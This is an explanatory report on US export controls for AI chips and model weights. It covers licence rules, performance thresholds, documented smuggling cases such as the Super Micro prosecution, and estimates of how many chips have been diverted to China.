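# Export controls on AI chips and model weights: diversion, released models and the limits of corporate structure

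## AI chips, model weights and export licences

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without government permission. States have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep those processors from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify the exports that need a licence.

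### Chips and weights

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images on a screen. GPUs also suit AI because drawing images and running neural networks both require an enormous number of small multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, call GPUs the state of the art for work that now ranges from graphics to supercomputing and AI. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chip makers, uses the broader term "AI accelerators".

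Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Training starts with more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file. To run the model, a chip loads the weights into memory. It then multiplies the input by them, layer by layer, once for each word or word fragment the model produces. Each pass takes roughly two operations per weight. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That is more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of measure in this field.

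Neither chips nor model weights are much use alone. Someone with the weights but no suitable chips can run a large model very slowly or not at all, and someone with chips but no weights has to train a model first, which takes far more computing than running one. But the two are very different things to regulate. A chip comes from one of a few factories, has a serial number, and can be in only one building at a time, whereas a weights file can be copied in hours and the original owner still has it afterwards.

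### How a licence works

An item's classification, destination, end user and end use determine whether its shipment needs a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

Sellers normally classify their own products using the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090 or a few related entries.

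BIS sorts destinations into country groups. The most important is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Macau the same way. Other groups include countries that are not under embargo but that BIS regards as a security or diversion concern. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporting advanced GPUs required a licence for about 40 countries before November 2026. Shipping H100s to an ordinary German company did not require one.

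Whether a shipment needs a licence also depends on the end user. If the German company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing, the same shipment needs a licence, because the rule is based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the subsidiary is. Sellers also need a licence to ship to organisations named on the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses one.

An export that passes the other tests can still need a licence because of its end use. Under the October 2022 rule, as Mondaq (2022) described it, some chips below the 3A090 thresholds needed a licence if the exporter knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also gave itself the power to tell a single company, in what the trade calls an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs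 a licence.

These rules also cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers (in-country), which are changes of user or use inside one foreign country. For example, a Singaporean reseller that sends controlled chips on to Shenzhen is re-exporting them and needs a licence under American law.

When a licence is necessary, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other agencies and decides under a stated review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show a reason to grant it. A presumption of approval is the reverse. Case-by-case review has no default, so officials weigh the particular buyer, chip and safeguards. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied a presumption of denial to D:5 countries, Macau and companies with a parent there,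 and a presumption of approval to the other countries on the list. A licence requirement is therefore different from a ban, though arguments about export controls often confuse the two.

The choice of review policy also affects how many licence applications exporters submit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, and the agency estimated that this change alone would add 100 applications a year.

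Some items that would otherwise need a licence can be exported under a licence exception, which sets conditions instead of requiring an application. For certain chips, the condition is that the exporter notify BIS beforehand.

### Measuring a chip

Everything above depends on whether a chip falls under 3A090, and BIS decides that with arithmetic. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

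TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the trillions of operations per second on the maker's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length stops a maker from raising or lowering the result by choosing a different format. BIS gives the example of a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, both of which come to 4,800.

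For the H100 the peak rate is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

That is the figure for "dense" arithmetic. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule doesn't count it. If a chip has several formats that give different totals, BIS uses the highest. If it has several processing units, BIS adds their totals together.

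The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres (counting only circuitry made with modern, non-planar transistors). The H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. This measure is meant to catch small, efficient chips. If the rules limited only total performance, a designer could split a powerful chip into several less powerful ones, and the buyer could connect more of them together.

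The two measures combine in the thresholds of 3A090:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that meets the criteria in any one row is covered. The H100 meets those in both of the top two rows, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The think tank IFP puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the TPP limit, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold but not for the 4,800 one. An exclusion for consumer hardware keeps a chip out of both categories if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. A third category, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds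 it data.

Thresholds like these encourage chipmakers to design chips that fall just below them. In the 2022 rule, BIS used the speed of the links between chips as its second test, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but otherwise much the same processors. BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training. In 2023 it replaced link speed with performance density (Mondaq, 2023). Nvidia then prepared three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described as exactly at the limit on both measures. The H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a die the size of the H100's. Its TPP is therefore about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2.

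SemiAnalysis also reported that one of these permitted chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. This is possible because running a model often depends less on arithmetic than on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory, which TPP does not measure. TPP is therefore a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for running a finished model, though a reasonable one for training. BIS seems to have recognised this, since its January 2026 policy limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

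Another weakness of TPP is that BIS calculates it from the highest rate the maker claims in a manual or brochure. This works for Nvidia's products, whose specifications are public, but less well for a factory that makes chips to somebody else's design. BIS found that customers might understate what a design could do, that contracts might stop the factory from examining the design file, and that a die below the threshold might later be packaged with others into a chip that exceeds it. In January 2025 it therefore required factories to presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a, unless a vetted designer attests otherwise or the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The factory or the packaging company can check the transistor count itself.

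### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and many then go into servers elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, that never enters the country, because it was made with American software or American-designed equipment.

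The version for advanced computing has three conditions. First, the item must be of a listed kind, such as a 3A090 chip or a computer containing one. Second, it must either be the direct product of listed US technology or software, such as chip-design tools, or come from a plant in which a "major component" is itself the direct product of US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts equipment used at any stage of production as essential, so one such machine is enough. Third, there must be "knowledge" that the item is going to a covered country, or to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

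An item that passes all these tests is "subject to the EAR", so the four questions about classification, destination, user and use apply to it, but it may not need a licence.

BIS says that making a chip above the thresholds is extremely hard without American technology, software or tools. As long as that remains true, nearly every advanced AI chip in the world falls within American jurisdiction. A factory that managed without them would be outside that jurisdiction.

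### How the rules developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the system in October 2022, with new controls on both advanced chips and the machines that make them, and at first the chip licences applied only to China. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds and extended the requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from going through third parties. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded the chip controls to the whole world and added the first control on model weights, for advanced models whose developers had not published them. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. And on 19 November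 2026 a new rule took effect which, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out, rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule together with its weights control, required licences for more destinations, and restricted chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. (The cut-off there is 12 million TPP in total, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts to about 750 H100s. Dividing by 15,800 gives 759.)

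### Who the controls are meant to stop

American officials often speak of keeping chips from "bad actors", and BIS has written of "malicious state and non-state actors". These terms cover several kinds of buyer that the law treats differently.

Embargoed states are the broadest category. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the embargoed states in group D:5, which include China, Iran, North Korea, Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic. Most of them have little or no AI industry, and in practice the chip rules are about China.

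The controls also cover military and intelligence users. The 2018 Act directs BIS to control items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military programmes threatening the United States or its allies. It also mentions human rights, which is relevant to surveillance. Special provisions cover Russian and Belarusian military users and the procurement firms that buy for those countries' defence industries and intelligence services. Separately, BIS names individual companies on the Entity List. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese firms involved in developing advanced chips, and in January 2025 it added another 16 organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

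Non-state groups, such as terrorists and criminals, are mentioned in the rules' stated purpose, but the rules are hardly designed to stop them. Anti-terrorism is one of the listed reasons for control under 3A090. But the thresholds are aimed at data-centre hardware, and a small group could run a small downloaded model on gaming cards that fall outside the category. Any protection against such groups therefore has to come mainly from measures other than chip licences.

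For the most advanced chips, the test is mostly the buyer's nationality. A Chinese online shop and a Chinese weapons laboratory both need a licence for Nvidia's B300, from the generation after the H100 and H200, and both face a presumption of denial. BIS justifies this breadth by arguing that China's government seeks these chips for its military and that a civilian buyer's chips can end up in military hands. That argument may not justify so broad a rule, but a narrower one would require BIS officials in Washington to distinguish between the two buyers. BIS has taken on that task for the H100 and H200. Since January 2026, exports of these chips to China have been eligible for case-by-case review if the exporter certifies, among other things, that no end-user or end-use control forbids the sale.

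### Direct sales, diversion and weights

Arguments about these controls tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether the United States should ban direct sales to a country, above all China. This is a question about thresholds and review policy, which the government tightened in 2023 and loosened for some chips in 2026. It has little to do with smuggling, since a person could think every existing rule was perfectly enforced and still want the rules to be stricter or looser.

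Another question is how to police diversion, which is already illegal. Diversion means that a controlled item goes to a buyer, place or use other than the one the parties declared or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) permitted. A Malaysian company that buys H100s and sends them to China without a licence breaks American law, whether or not the original sale to Malaysia needed a licence. BIS reported persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and conceded that its rules had "not entirely prevented" diversion.

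People disagree about whether to license more sales in advance or spend more on enforcement. If all sales to Malaysia require a licence, the check happens before the chips leave. The seller has to name the buyer, BIS can refuse, and an unlicensed shipment is itself a violation, so investigators do not have to show that the seller knew about an onward sale to China. But every honest buyer in the country also has to wait for a licence, and the review depends on what officials can find out about a company thousands of miles away. More spending on enforcement does not affect ordinary trade, but much of it takes effect after the chips have gone, when it may be too late to recover them.

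In late 2026 the US government required licences for five countries that it considered to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also began sending additional export-control officers to embassies, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted in the article, thought the new rules would be a large change if there was "at least half-hearted enforcement". He seems right that their effect depends on enforcement, because a licence requirement that nobody checks adds paperwork for the companies that comply and little burden for those that don't.

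This scheme does not clearly cover renting chips over a network. When a Chinese company rents time on H100s in Malaysia, no chip moves to China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was not itself an export, and the firm doubts that the agency has clear authority for everything in its November rule.

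The remaining question is whether to control model weights. Export law can in principle treat a file as it treats a chip, with a classification, a destination and a licence, and for 22 months the American regulations contained an entry that did so. But chip controls are workable mostly because chips are made slowly, in few factories, and have to be physically shipped. None of this is true of a file, so we can infer little from the success or failure of chip controls about how well the same law would work for weights.

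## How chips sold in one country reach barred buyers in another

A diverted chip usually goes through several legal sales before anyone breaks the law. For example, Nvidia may legally sell it to a server maker, which may legally sell it to a company in Malaysia. These sellers may never see the illegal shipment to China, and the people who arrange it take care to hide it.

### What each seller knows

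Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, describes the usual chain. TSMC makes the chip to the designer's plans, an equipment maker builds it into a server, and the server passes through several resellers.

The chip designer knows which chip models it has sold to each server maker, and how many, but it relies largely on the server maker for information about what happens to them afterwards. When Nvidia sells H100s to a server maker in California, the sale is domestic and needs no export licence. Even a thorough check of that customer will not show Nvidia where the finished servers end up.

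The server maker knows more, because it has the buyer's name, a delivery address and usually a statement of who will use the machines. It can check the Entity List for the buyer, trace the parent company and ask whether the buyer has a data centre for the servers. But most of this information comes from the buyer, so false documents can defeat the checks. An employee who wants the sale to go through can also defeat them.

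When a server maker sells through a distributor or reseller, it may know only that intermediary, which in turn may know only its own customer. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, says in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that gaps in enforcement remain even with specific red flags for resellers and distributors. It calls for stronger and more consistent verification of intermediaries.

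The next link is the declared buyer, the company that the paperwork names as the end user. A pass-through company that forwards the servers looks much the same on paper as an honest buyer that installs them. Somebody has to visit the building to tell them apart, and the local customs service has no duty to enforce an American licence requirement. The last link is the actual user, which generally knows what it has bought but is in China and has no reason to tell the manufacturer.

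Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "knowledge" of a violation includes awareness of a high probability of one, so a seller can't escape liability by declining to ask. Proving that awareness can be hard, and is easiest when investigators have the messages in which people discussed the plan. Prosecutors say they have such messages in the largest case so far.

### The Super Micro case

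Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people associated with it. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the sealed indictment to 17 March and its unsealing to 19 March. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was then a director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

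The fullest official account is the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the indictment and stresses that its contents are allegations. According to that account, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had a licence for these exports.

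Super Micro's approval process required a plausible end user. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly met this requirement by preparing false records showing that Company-1 would keep the servers. If so, two of the people who helped deceive the compliance staff were senior colleagues on the sales side, one of them a board member.

The Justice Department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction between 2024 and 2025. The only figure it gives for servers that reached China is "at least approximately $510 million", for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often give $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. The true amount may be much closer to that figure, since prosecutors also refer to billions of dollars' worth of sales to Chinese buyers, but they have not published a total for what arrived.

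Two physical checks came later. Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, and the defendants allegedly prepared for its inspections by putting thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where the real ones should have been. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports that, according to the indictment, one of the auditors was away from the site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun brought him photographs and videos of the staged machines.

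The Commerce Department carried out the other check. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates it to December 2025, when Sun allegedly helped to stage dummy servers again and made false statements to a Commerce officer. It is unclear whether the deception worked. The Justice Department calls it an attempt to pass the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and the indictment followed within about three months. Detecting the deception during the inspection would still not have stopped the $510 million of servers from reaching China, because they had left about seven months earlier.

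Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The first three were in the March charges. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Prosecutors still have to prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court, and the Justice Department described him as a fugitive.

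Liaw's trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The lawyer said the company's response could produce documents that mattered to the defence.

Super Micro itself is not a defendant, as the company noted on the day of the indictment in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It said the alleged conduct broke its policies, put Liaw and Chang on leave, and ended its relationship with Sun. It began an internal investigation in April. Fortune (2026) reports that some investors wanted more managers removed, given how long Liaw had worked with the chief executive, and that the company took several personnel actions. In August, Super Micro said its current senior leaders had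 not known of the scheme. Jacobs recalls that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had already resigned as the company's auditor in 2024 over concerns about weak controls.

Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry announced on 13 November 2026 that it had also been investigating Super Micro, and complained of limited cooperation. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, the company replied that it had been responsive. The investigation concerns possible false declarations in server purchases, which Singapore can pursue under its own law regardless of its position on American licences.

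The indictment does not identify Company-1 or the Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* cites reports that the intermediary was Thai and that servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Alibaba denies receiving any banned Nvidia hardware.

### Gatekeeper, Taiwan and Lui

Three other cases, all smaller, involve different points in the chain.

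In December 2025, prosecutors made public a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to the charges, more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips. CyberScoop, which obtained the court documents, reports that the plea agreement treats the full $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses.

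Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in connection with the scheme. The complaint against Gong alleges that straw purchasers obtained chips by claiming they were for American customers or for customers in countries that needed no licence. The chips went to warehouses inside the United States, where workers relabelled them as generic computer parts before export. Extending licence requirements to more countries, such as Malaysia or Thailand, would not stop purchases made for a declared American customer, because on paper these involve no export.

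In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers. They called a Taiwan-based senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure", and the accused also include Super Micro employees. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the scheme involved 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and that this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. If the charges are proven, they would show that a chip designer's own staff, like a server maker's, can divert chips to barred buyers.

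Greg Lui's alleged scheme was the simplest. Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles, allegedly told American manufacturers that the servers he bought were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence at the time, and then had freight forwarders send them on. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces three counts against him and includes an FBI official's statement that he allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

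The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, with a packing list that showed delivery to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The official may therefore have been told in writing where the servers went, which the American manufacturer did not know. The indictment also says that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in 2024, an odd source of income for a firm that claimed to be supplying data centres.

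| Case | Hardware | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro (United States, March 2026) | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China in weeks | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty, with trial in March 2027; Chang is a fugitive |
| Gatekeeper (United States, December 2025) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; prosecutors charged Gong and Yuan |
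| Keelung (Taiwan, August 2026) | 130 B300 servers | Allegation; nine people charged |
| Lui (United States, October 2026) | More than $300 million of servers | Allegation; one person charged |

The proof in these cases so far comes from guilty pleas rather than trials. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes one of the smaller prosecutions, in which three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand.

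### What Chinese and Asian trade records show

C4ADS (2026) traced the trade from the buyer's end, rather than from the seller's as court cases do. Using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, it identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

One route is direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts and through companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Another route is transshipment. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third route is opaque ownership. The example is Megaspeed,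 a Singapore company whose $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports are already under American scrutiny, though C4ADS does not present that sum as an amount diverted.

The university purchases and the shipments together come to about $15 million, or 3% of what Super Micro's alleged conspirators sent to China in a few weeks. C4ADS's method explains this gap better than exaggeration by prosecutors does. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so it missed any servers that smugglers labeled as generic computer parts. The average shipment in its data was worth $268,000, slightly less than the roughly $281,000 Lui allegedly paid for each H100 server ($7.6 million for 27). So the records seem to cover people who moved roughly one server at a time and declared it more or less honestly. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

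The records are more useful for showing who wants the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, following a Reuters investigation, reports that four universities bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips in 2025 and 2026. One of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025. The A100 is from the generation before the H100. A purchase like this shows that the chips were available in China, but not how or when they got there. Nvidia could legally sell A100s to many Chinese customers until the autumn of 2022, and some of those chips must have changed hands since.

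According to The Wire China, the data firm WireScreen analyzed more than 3,800 procurement tenders from the People's Liberation Army between 2019 and 2025 and found that military units and academies had asked for specific models of chip 540 times. Nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. This is good evidence that the military wanted the chips, but the tenders don't show whether it received them, so they are only weak evidence that diversion supplied them.

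### Legal in China, and profitable

Chinese institutions can publicly invite bids for restricted chips because Chinese law does not forbid buying or selling them. The American prohibition legally covers a resale between two companies in Shenzhen, which is a "transfer (in-country)" under the EAR, but American police can't make arrests there and Chinese police have no reason to. The practical penalties are being added to the Entity List or being arrested on a later trip abroad, and a small trading firm with no American business may not worry much about either.

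As a result, China has an ordinary second-hand market for these chips. Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* describes an underground trade at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market in June 2023. When reporters returned that December, after Washington had widened the controls, the vendors they had spoken to were gone, and nobody could say why. The later tenders show that the trade continued elsewhere.

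The incentive to divert chips is the higher price they fetch in China. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold there for roughly 50% more than in the United States. If Lui's alleged order of 27 servers had earned that premium, hardware that cost $7.6 million would have sold for $11.4 million. The $3.8 million difference on that single order would have had to cover freight, false paperwork and the participants' shares. The premium exists because of the controls, and stricter enforcement raises it by making the chips scarcer in China, which increases the reward for anyone who still gets them through.

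Nvidia disputes that the trade is profitable. It argues that diverted servers don't last because they get no official support or software updates, and after Lui's arrest it called smuggling "a losing proposition" (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). The lack of support must make the machines worth less, but buyers who knew about this were still paying more than the American price.

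### Russia, Iran and non-state groups

Almost all the evidence concerns China. The prosecutions above all involve customers in mainland China or Hong Kong, although the Gatekeeper announcement also mentions unnamed "other destinations". Gerut (2026) revisits an earlier export-control case involving Super Micro and Iran, but that case predates controls on AI chips.

Russia is the main exception. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade data, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,000 Dell servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $300 million, to Russia that year. The shipments would be similar in scale to the Lui case, but the claim rests on a press investigation rather than a court finding.

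There is no comparable publicly known case of a terrorist or criminal group obtaining data-centre chips for its own use. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because investigators look hardest for large shipments to China and could easily miss a few servers. But such a group would also have little reason to try, because a rack of H100s needs a lot of power, cooling and staff to run it, and anyone with a modest project can rent computing time instead.

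## How many chips have been diverted to China

The best public estimate, from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, is that buyers in China had obtained the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s in breach of American rules by the end of 2025. The 90% interval is wide, running from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's computing power, or about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

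Epoch converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and the older A100 as about a third. The estimate covers chips physically moved into China but not chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch made two estimates, one of the chips that leave the legal supply chain and one of the chips that reach buyers in China. Every diverted chip does both, so the estimates should roughly agree, and a large disagreement would be a sign that one of them is wrong.

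### From public allegations to a total

Epoch listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors and journalists made public in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents. The servers that Super Micro allegedly sold to Company-1 contribute about 141,000, and the gap between what Megaspeed imported and what it seemed to have installed contributes 111,000. The next largest case is about 10,000, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

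This tally takes both big cases at face value, while Epoch's model uses a range for each. Prosecutors have not published a total for the Super Micro servers that reached China, so Epoch uses a range from $1.25 billion to the full $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is press reporting, the range is zero to 50,000 chips. At the bottom of both ranges, the 282,000 total falls to about 100,000. Epoch also applies a general discount for false or exaggerated claims, treating reports as about 80% accurate in the middle case.

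The other adjustment goes upwards, because some diversion never becomes public. Epoch divides by a detection rate, the share of diverted chips that has come to light, and its median guess is 25%. The actual calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation: a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, works out the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of answers. But a version with single numbers shows roughly what happens. Taking the middle of each range, Super Micro contributes 106,000, Megaspeed 55,500 and everyone else 30,000, which makes about 191,000. With the 80% discount that becomes 153,000, and then:

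153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this side, which is not far off. The same 153,000 gives very different totals at other detection rates:

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

For the same allegations, a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Epoch's 90% interval for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost exactly the range in the table, which suggests that most of the uncertainty is about the rate.

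Epoch gives the input's range as 10% to 80% in its main text, but as 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a footnote. The choice barely affects the central estimate but matters for the low end of the total, which in the simplified version would be 255,000 instead of 191,000.

The evidence for 25% is also thin. Epoch drew on estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, but those rates are themselves guesses about hidden behaviour. Epoch argues that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, and it fits the Super Micro case, in which one investigation uncovered two years of sales.

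Applying a single detection rate to every case may also be wrong. At 25%, three diverted chips go unnoticed for every one that becomes public. Since two companies dominate the tally, the unnoticed chips would have to come from several more operations of that size or an enormous number of small ones. Billion-dollar schemes are presumably harder to hide than a few servers. If 80% of the volume from schemes as large as those two became public and only 10% of the rest, the same allegations would imply about 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is well inside Epoch's interval but considerably below its median. But investigations take a long time to become public. Officials had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment revealed the case, and other large cases could be at that stage now.

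### From Chinese vendors to a total

Epoch bases its resale estimate on the grey market inside China, where sellers advertise. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year.

The vendor counts come from news investigations. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch's range for that year is 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, when fewer reporters published counts, Epoch widens the range to between 20 and 200.

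Sales per vendor are much less certain. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch assumes 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. It allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months, about $400 million of them by one firm, Gate of the Era.

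A rough calculation for 2024 can use the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips. That comes to 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports and never deal with a vendor, so Epoch scales the result up, assuming that about 82% of chips pass through the market:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

A few very large vendors would push the true total higher. The possible totals range from fewer than 8,000 chips, if 38 vendors sold 204 each, to 1.8 million, if 150 vendors sold 12,000 each. Some chips may be counted twice, because brokers can sell to one another or advertise the same stock. Vendors also have some reason to exaggerate when talking to journalists or prospective customers.

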